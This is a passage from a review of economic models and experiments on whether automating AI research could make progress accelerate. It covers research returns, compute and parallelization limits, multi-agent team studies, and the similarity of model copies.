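Cunningham and colleagues trace the loop through the capability of AI models, without assuming that AI can already do all research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research (λ/β), the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and the number of points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

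They take the return to research to be 1, because training efficiency, AI laboratories' staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

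To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded. To meet the threshold over the whole period, AI would have had to make the staff about twelve times as productive.

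Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain and the 16 points do not quite match. Research also needs inputs other than labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the other inputs stay the same, making labour four times as productive raises research effort by only about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

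Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. Ho (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main training run. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large the share is.

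The 9 per cent figure for the whole period may also understate the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to rise as AI becomes able to do more of the work, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They suggest another way to estimate the same quantity. Older research on the trade-off between training and running AI models implies that one more point of capability is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the gain in research effort. To reach the threshold, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending if the figure is 30 per cent, and practically all of it if the figure is 15 per cent.

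### Computing power for experiments

An AI system working as a researcher usually has to test its ideas for better training methods, and adding copies of the system does not add the computing power those tests need. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training.

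A shortage of computing power for experiments can greatly weaken the feedback loop. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, and each can partly make up for the other. If computing power is fixed, the simplest such formula makes research effort proportional to N^(1/3), where N is research labour. A thousand times as many copies then produce only ten times as much research effort, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ/β > 3. If each experiment instead needs a fixed amount of labour and computing power, additional copies achieve nothing once all the computing power is in use. The shortage hardly matters if careful thought can replace most experiments.

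*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI laboratories can substitute between labour and computing power, based on how they responded when the relative prices of the two changed. The estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Much depends on whether experiments have to get larger as AI models do. If a small model is enough to test an idea, better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If only tests near the size of the best models are informative, each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. The finding that most past improvements in algorithms worked better in larger models supports the pessimistic view. If training compute stayed fixed, researchers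 might invent algorithms that they could not use to full effect. But Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories may have found such algorithms because they were building larger and larger models. If their computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing size.

Tadepalli's estimate leaves out computing power for experiments. It therefore describes when AI could replace human thinking in research. If experiments are the constraint, it overstates the chance of acceleration.

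### Tasks that AI cannot do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, emphasises a different bottleneck, the research tasks left to people. If AI can do only some tasks, adding more of it helps less and less because progress increasingly depends on the others.

Tadepalli's model puts a number on this. Suppose people have to do a share x of all research tasks and AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. Everyone can then concentrate on the remaining tasks. If no task can make up for a lack of another, research effort rises by a factor of 1/x. If tasks can partly make up for each other, it rises by

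(1/x)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is 0 when no substitution between tasks is possible and larger when substitution is easier.

| Share of tasks left to people | Largest possible gain, no substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 370-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | about 130,000-fold |

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, taken from an existing model of AI and economic growth, but considers values from 0 to 0.83. The gain from automating 90 per cent of research could therefore be only tenfold or enormous, and no direct measurement of σ for AI research settles which.

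Unlimited AI labour cannot accelerate progress forever if the share of tasks left to people stays the same. Automating more tasks with a fixed amount of AI labour cannot do so either, because the same copies have to cover more work. Tadepalli therefore argues that for progress to keep accelerating, the cost of running AI must fall fast enough to increase the number of copies, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough to give those copies useful work.

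Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon of AI models to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025, and Tadepalli attributes just under half of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. In METR's set of 96 tasks with timed human attempts, longer tasks account for a rapidly falling share of the work, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. On these figures, automation is about 3.5 times as fast as the condition requires.

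This part of the calibration assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Choosing which question to study may take an experienced researcher an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's tasks may also differ from the research that laboratories do.

Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, and the growth in efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an acceleration. The model also limits λ to at most 1, which rules out by assumption that copies gain more from working together than they lose through duplication.

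Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up some parts of its own development and not others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI researchers make one of them a thousand times more efficient. Training still needs about half as much computing power as before, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, with rapid progress where results are easy to check and slower progress elsewhere.

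### From AI software to technology as a whole

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a large increase in AI research labour would do to technology in general. They use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which they take from Bloom and colleagues. With research labour growing at 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year. They then calculate how much research labour it would take to fit a century of progress at that rate into ten years.

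Progress would have to be ten times as fast. With λ at 0.75, raising the growth rate tenfold immediately takes about 21.5 times as much research labour (10^(1/0.75)). Because ideas get harder to find, research labour then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 600-fold.

The requirement is sensitive to λ. If λ/β stays the same, the requirement is about 290-fold when λ is 1, 2,900-fold when λ is 0.5, and nearly three-million-fold when λ is 0.2, the average from the meta-analysis of research inputs.

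All of these are below the increase MacAskill and Moorhouse project even in their conservative case. They estimate that AI research effort could currently grow about 25-fold a year, from tenfold gains in the efficiency of running models and a 2.5-fold rise in computing power. In the conservative case, it grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches total human research effort, a ten-million-fold increase. The equation then gives more than three hundred years of progress in ten years.

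A ten-million-fold increase is far larger than any that economists have observed, so the shape of the equation matters more than the exact value of λ. With a constant λ of 0.75, such an increase would immediately multiply the growth rate of technology by about 180,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a formula in which growth depends on the logarithm of research labour. It gives the same result as the original for a small increase, but a ten-million-fold increase raises growth only about 13-fold, even before ideas get harder to find. A ceiling on how much research can run in parallel would have a similar effect. The prediction of a century of progress in a decade may therefore fail even if λ is 0.75 today.

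Laboratory work, clinical trials and the construction of equipment would also slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly enough to raise the average, and that abundant AI labour could design far better experiments. They also expect an AI system to be expert in many fields at once, so that it could apply a result from one field to another. It would then recombine ideas without contact between researchers, which could raise the value of each copy without raising λ. But a century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics and software would change daily life much less than the last century's progress did, unless it also improved medicine, energy and manufacturing.

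Progress in several fields can reinforce itself even when no single field can. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model a network of fields that contribute to one another, with AI as one part of the economy. Suppose that a one per cent improvement in software raises the annual addition to software by 0.7 per cent and the annual addition to hardware by 0.4 per cent, and that hardware has the same effects in reverse. Software alone falls short, because the additions have to rise by more than 1 per cent for growth to accelerate. If both improve by 1 per cent, however, the additions to each rise by 1.1 per cent, and growth in both accelerates. (Mathematically, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects exceeds 1.)

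A similar loop can run through revenue, since a company with better AI earns more and buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. This loop relieves the shortage of computing power for experiments, but it is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build. It also makes the historical record harder to interpret, since laboratories added researchers and chips at the same time.

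### What AI labour has produced so far

By 2026, AI was doing a lot of work inside the companies that develop it, but most of the published figures measure activity or opinion and come from those companies. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but the amount of research did not necessarily rise as much. An engineer who spends half her time on code and does that half eight times as fast completes about 1.8 times as much work overall. The additional code may also be less useful.

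Surveys give gains closer to that figure. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, respondents said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of the size of today's gains, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

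Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's work on its models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to produce the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, has published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each. Even if accurate, the figure does not imply a large acceleration. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work completely and people did the rest no faster than before, the company would get through at most 35 per cent more work.

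Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement by comparing their decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. It reported that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for its 2025 models. If that result holds outside the company, people may do less of the choosing of research directions than sceptics expect.

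None of these figures separates the effect of having more AI researchers from the effect of having better ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary the amounts of labour and computing power they give research teams, using AI labour because it is cheaper than hiring people. If some teams had twice as many copies of the same model and twice the computing power for experiments, the difference between their progress and that of other teams would be the first direct evidence on λ for AI. It would cost less to survey research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

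## Since 2024: what happens when many AI agents work together

Researchers have not needed a whole laboratory to start testing how AI copies add up. In smaller experiments they vary how many AI agents work on a task and whether the agents can communicate. (An agent is an AI copy that can act as well as write, for example by running programs or searching the web.)

Copies of one model differ from newly hired people in ways that could raise or lower λ. They all start with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a new copy is immediately as able as the existing ones. It can also read the full record of what another copy has tried, whereas a person usually gets a short summary from a colleague. But copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes and propose the same ideas. In Berliant and Fujita's model, two partners who share all their knowledge create nothing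 together. Copies start out with the same knowledge, and only their instructions and what they find while working set them apart.

Reading takes computing power too. If ten copies each write 10,000 words of notes and read everyone else's, they read 900,000 words in total. A hundred copies would read 99 million, 110 times as many. Having every copy read all the others' notes therefore becomes a burden in large groups, as it does for people, even though copies read much faster.

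### Sharing out a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared lone agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total budget as a lone agent, about 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so each agent did less work in a larger team.

In one structure, a manager agent assigned the work and checked the results. In another, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

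| Tasks | Success rate of a lone agent | Change with a manager | Change with separate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Agents that debated as equals did 9 per cent better than a lone agent at web research and 6 per cent better at office tasks. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did about as well as a lone agent.

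The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could study company filings while another read news about regulation. But making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, lay out the stone and craft the wall. Teams split this into separate jobs, most of them unnecessary, and used their tokens on messages.

More agents also needed more discussion. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a formula which implies that doubling a team from four agents to eight roughly triples the number of turns. In teams of up to nine, one of Google's models did best with seven agents, and a more capable one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. They also concluded that teams rarely help once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. That rule is less certain, because the estimate behind it is not statistically reliable after they account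 for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

These results do not show what additional independent researchers would contribute, because when agents worked separately, the system used all their outputs, good and bad, instead of picking the best. In science, people can ignore nine failed attempts and use the tenth.

### More attempts or more exchange

A better test compares a communicating team with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. Adding agents who work alone only adds attempts, so any further gain from a team must come from exchange. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games whose rules the player has to work out. Their agents were all copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no manager or assigned roles. Team members posted their findings,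 failures and scores in a shared log.

A single agent completed a game in only 8 of 1,600 attempts, or 0.5 per cent.

| Number of agents | Games completed by at least one lone agent | Games completed by a communicating team | Lone agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

With five agents, more attempts alone raised the success rate from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent, and exchange between the agents raised it further, to 8 per cent. Teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of lone agents, but matching a team's success rate with lone agents would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three used, or 4.9 times as many as a team of five.

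The number of lone agents needed to match a team grew as about the 1.8 power of the team's size. I would not take this as evidence that λ is close to 2, because 33 of the 40 successes by teams of five came from two of the 25 games. Completing a game also requires passing every level, so a modest lead in skill can produce a large lead in completed games. Teams of five got within five levels of the end in 64 per cent of attempts, against 53 per cent for the best of five lone agents, a much smaller difference than in completed games.

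Agents working alone did better than communicating agents until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues also tested teams of five on two games where communication normally helped, but gave each member only a fifth of the usual number of moves. These teams did worse than a single agent with the usual number.

The advantage also appeared in work closer to research. One task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 lone agents and 20 teams of three for up to three hours each, so both groups had the same total time. The best team's program filled 94.5 per cent of the space, and the best lone agent's filled 88.3 per cent. In that team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the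 first agent's message and made it fast enough to use. A third improved it by also counting contact with the rectangle's edges.

These figures compare the best runs, so they are better evidence of what a team can achieve than of what it usually achieves. The benefit seems to depend on agents being able to tell whether they are making progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where partial progress is hard to judge, two communicating agents did no better than two working alone.

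Part of the gain may come from avoiding duplication, because team members were instructed to choose different approaches. Park and colleagues did not separate this benefit from the benefit of team members building on one another's discoveries.

### Ten teams of ten

Results from teams of three and five agents are weak evidence of what thousands of copies would do. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents, using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The 12 tasks included writing formal proofs, speeding up programs for graphics chips and finding the source of groundwater pollution. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and team members shared an online forum.

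On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, a lone agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1, and a communicating team of ten averaged 79.0. Nine more attempts added 17 points, and communication added about 10 more. The team of ten outscored the best of ten lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested one. The single team's score fell on all four tasks when it grew from 64 agents to 100.

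A simple formula explains why separate teams do well. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of n independent attempts averages

mean + a(n) · spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores and a(n) is a number that grows slowly with n. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the machine-learning task, lone agents had a spread of 11.8 and teams of ten had a spread of 8.5.

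- A hundred lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams make only a tenth as many attempts, but each attempt is so much better that they still win. A single team of 100 makes one attempt, so it relies entirely on its average. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win. It predicts poorly on tasks where many agents fail completely or reach the maximum score.

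Good solutions spread quickly within teams. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think this copying helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single approach, as in Derex and Boyd's fully connected human groups. The evidence on very large teams is limited, though, because they ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, which may explain some of the decline.

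A manager did not help here. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn directly from one another. A manager was useful in Kim, Gu and colleagues' financial tasks because the work was easy to divide, but nobody knows in advance how to divide a search for a new method.

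Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding time. On the machine-learning task, giving a lone agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score by only 0.7 points. Using two agents for 6 hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. Two agents working at the same time achieved more than one working for longer, which is what a λ above 1 would mean in Kuruc's terms. But this is only one task, and the gain from a second agent is weak evidence about the gain from a hundredth.

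When agents worked alone, the first 50 achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 achieved. That amounts to a very low λ, but all the agents worked on one problem and only the best answer counted. Across a whole field, more copies could work on other problems, at least until they reached the parallelization ceiling, the most research labour the field can use productively at once.

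The cost of tokens may limit the size of agent teams before performance does. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications together, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

### How alike the copies are

If two copies make the same mistake, the second adds little. *PACE* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, includes a formula for the number of independent answers that K similar ones are worth:

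K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between copies in whether they answer correctly. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For 16 attempts at each question on a difficult multiple-choice test, ρ was 0.49, so the 16 were worth about 1.9 independent attempts. At that correlation, a thousand attempts would be worth only 2.04. But five agents that each saw a different view of a problem had a ρ of just 0.07, so they were worth 3.9 independent agents.

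The formula fits voting better than search, because a shared mistake can win a vote, while a search needs only one success. Some of the correlation arises because some questions are harder than others, which would affect people too.

Open-ended questions show more directly whether models have different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 requests with no single right answer. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most models' answers compared it to a river. Mixing models from different companies may therefore add less variety than one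 might expect.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same request are bound to resemble one another. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time involved a river, but the rest used dozens of other images. The main gap in the evidence is that neither group collected answers from people, who might also mention rivers often when asked for a metaphor about time.

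Metaphors are also a poor guide to research ideas. Experiments in which agents search for solutions are closer to research, and they suggest that more capable agents can duplicate more of each other's work. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) reports that when agents reasoned more, they crowded onto the most informative paths. Each agent was at least as likely to succeed on its own, but the group explored fewer paths and gained less from communicating. Something similar can happen among people when every good researcher recognises the same promising lead. Communication may reduce variety further. Wang and colleagues cite work by Chen, Tong and others (2026) in which interaction between agents narrowed the range of ideas they proposed.

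*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, offers related evidence from scientists who use AI. It covers the natural sciences from early machine learning to language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. Yet as *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) recounts, the same study found that AI adoption reduced the variety of topics scientists studied as a group. Counting papers would therefore overstate the gain if many of them overlap. Hao and colleagues caution that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and AI may attract people to topics that already have plenty of data.

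### Whether copies could be more varied than people

Copies of an AI model are similar by default, but developers may be able to change that. People in one field also share textbooks, teachers and fashions, and retraining someone in another field takes years. An operator can give each copy different instructions, papers and tools, or train some copies on chemistry and others on statistics. If that works, a thousand copies could approach a problem in more ways than a thousand people with similar degrees.

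Several results support part of this case. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. In the study of multi-agent search, a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, led agents to consider more options for some models and tasks.

Variety also helped in one of Park and colleagues' experiments, in which four agents tried to make the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. One agent kept working on a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. It combined this version with a teammate's design, and the team finished at 1,957 bytes. The best of the four agents that worked alone reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

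However, none of these experiments compares the variety among copies of a model with the variety among people. Giving copies different instructions may not remove a blind spot that comes from their shared training. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed different models. Those with a manager did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the strong model, and those without one did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. Because the mixed teams included weaker models, these results don't isolate the effect of variety. A fair test would use equally able models trained on different material.

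### The apple-picking model

Even copies that never duplicate one another's work may all run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, illustrate this with a drawing of two apple trees. A person has picked four apples from all over one tree, while a robot has picked four from only the lower branches of the other, because it cannot reach higher. The two have made equal progress, but the robot has used up a larger share of the apples it can reach.

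In the model, the share of apples left on the tree is

q · e^(−H−R) + (1 − q) · e^(−H)

where q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and H and R are the amounts of searching by people and robots, adjusted for how fast each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose 100 improvements to an algorithm remain and an agent can find 40 of them. Each run of the agent finds half of whatever is left of those 40. Each week, a person finds 10 per cent of all the improvements that are left.

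| Runs of the agent | Improvements found | Weeks one person would need to find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 4.8 |

Running the agent twice yields less than twice the progress, and no number of runs matches five weeks of a person's work. The exponent on agent labour falls as the labour grows, from about 0.58 between one and two runs to about 0.09 between four and eight. A single λ for AI copies would not capture this decline.

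Progress jumps again when a better model arrives, because it can make discoveries that the previous model could not. Cunningham and Shetty show that this process could sustain itself without people if enough discoveries lie just beyond each model's abilities, because making them helps to build an even better model.

They offer some early examples in support. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 worked, for an improvement of about 11 per cent, but most of these were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a training method invented by people cut the time by 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of an agent's optimisation work in March 2026 at about a week of professional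 labour in one place and about a month in another. Models have improved since then, so their optimisation work is probably worth more now.

The model leaves out exchange between agents, which may extend what they can do. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 64 lone agents all failed to complete one of the games, but teams of five completed it 65 per cent of the time. On Wang and colleagues' hardest proof task, an average team of ten scored 23.2 out of 100, while the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0. A modest number of extra runs of the same agent would not have closed either gap. Exchange may raise the limit on what agents can do, but presumably does not remove it.

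### The size of human research teams

AI copies may also change how many people work together. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, predicts that human teams will first grow and then shrink. In his model, a leader chooses and judges projects, and the other members carry them out. AI makes projects cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of them, but AI also takes over some of the members' tasks.

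Suppose AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. With Fourie's benchmark values, automating half of the tasks lets the laboratory take on about 4.5 times as much work. People still do half of that work, so the team needs 2.2 times as many members. It needs 6.4 times as many at 90 per cent automation, and team size peaks at about 93 per cent. At 99 per cent the team needs only 2.5 times as many members, and at 100 per cent only the leader is left. These numbers depend on the leader being able to direct far more work than before, and on wages staying the same as laboratories hire.

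For fields where AI could eventually do every task, Fourie's central forecast is that team size will peak in early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI as soon as it is capable, and in mid-2028 if adoption takes time. If adoption stops somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent of these tasks, there is only about an even chance that team size peaks at all. He expects the first declines in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science. Teams may keep growing in fields with a lot of physical work, such as organic chemistry.

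So far there is no sign of either phase. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable link between AI's progress and the number of authors on their papers. This is not surprising, since only 20 per cent of the quantitative social scientists in a survey in early 2026 regularly used coding agents. He proposes testing the forecast with papers published up to the end of 2029. If the forecast is right, the number of co-authors will become a poor measure of contact in those fields, because it will fall even if researchers and their AI agents exchange more ideas.

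## 2026: limits on how much research can run in parallel

AI companies may soon have far more research labour than anyone has tried in an agent experiment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as human experts without costing more to run than today's systems.

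If λ is constant, each doubling of such a workforce speeds up research by the same factor, whatever its size. In this section, N is the combined research labour of people and AI copies, and A is the level of technology or, for AI research, the quality of AI software.

### A ceiling on useful research

Phil Trammell rejects this extrapolation in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). He explains his argument, which starts from nonrivalry, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A carmaker that doubles its factories and workers can at least double its output, but a laboratory that does the same research twice still has only one idea. Additional researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

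Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They cannot double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, however many of them there are. They have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

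In his model, useful research labour is the smaller of two quantities: the labour available, N, and a parallelization ceiling, P, which is the most labour that researchers can use productively at one time. In the notation used here,

(dA/dt)/A = c · min(N, P)^λ · A^(−β)

When N is below P, this is the ordinary idea production function. Above P, more researchers add nothing until P rises. P rises when people invent better ways to divide, coordinate and combine research, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. He cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example.

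Earlier models of AI research include a penalty for working in parallel. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) represents it with a λ of at most 1, and Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a separate parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. But with a penalty of this kind, enough researchers can still speed up research by any amount. If λ is one half, a hundredfold speedup takes ten thousand times as many researchers.

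Trammell's ceiling also differs from the one in Tadepalli's model in that it remains even after full automation. Tadepalli's comes from tasks that AI cannot do, so it disappears once AI can do everything.

Trammell thinks past research was usually short of researchers rather than ways to use them. If he is right, historical estimates of λ contain almost no information about the ceiling, because N rarely reached it.

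### Whether the ceiling rises fast enough

Once AI can do all AI research, better software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI, so N grows in proportion to A. Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how fast the ceiling on parallel research rises in response.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the limit on parallel research makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

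In a simple version of the model, suppose the ceiling rises by p per cent for each one per cent improvement in software, and research labour has already reached that ceiling. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λp−β), so it rises over time only if p is greater than β/λ.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months, and calculate that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table uses the same figures but adds a ceiling, which their calculation doesn't have.

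| Rise in the ceiling per 1% improvement in software | Change in growth rate with each doubling of efficiency | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | +31% | 1.4 years |
| 0.85% | +13% | 2.9 years |
| 0.72% | none | never |
| 0.5% | −19% | never |

A modest shortfall in the ceiling's growth therefore doubles the time, and a larger one prevents the acceleration. The λ of 1.40 is weak evidence that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, because some of the progress credited to research may have come from growing computing power, as Chan and colleagues warn. The value of p at which acceleration stops depends only on the ratio of β to λ, which is also uncertain.

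In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued from historical evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In Trammell's model, the loop still cannot accelerate on fixed inputs if software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. But if software has improved faster, that no longer shows that the loop will accelerate, because nobody has measured p.

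### Steps that have to wait for one another

One of Trammell's two reasons for a ceiling is that many experiments consist of steps that must be done in order. In a training run, for example, each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let a laboratory do more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or better methods.

A laboratory also cannot avoid working in sequence by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that if a model had ten trillion parameters and each could take only two values, just storing all the possible versions would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

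Computer scientists describe the effect of sequential steps with Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

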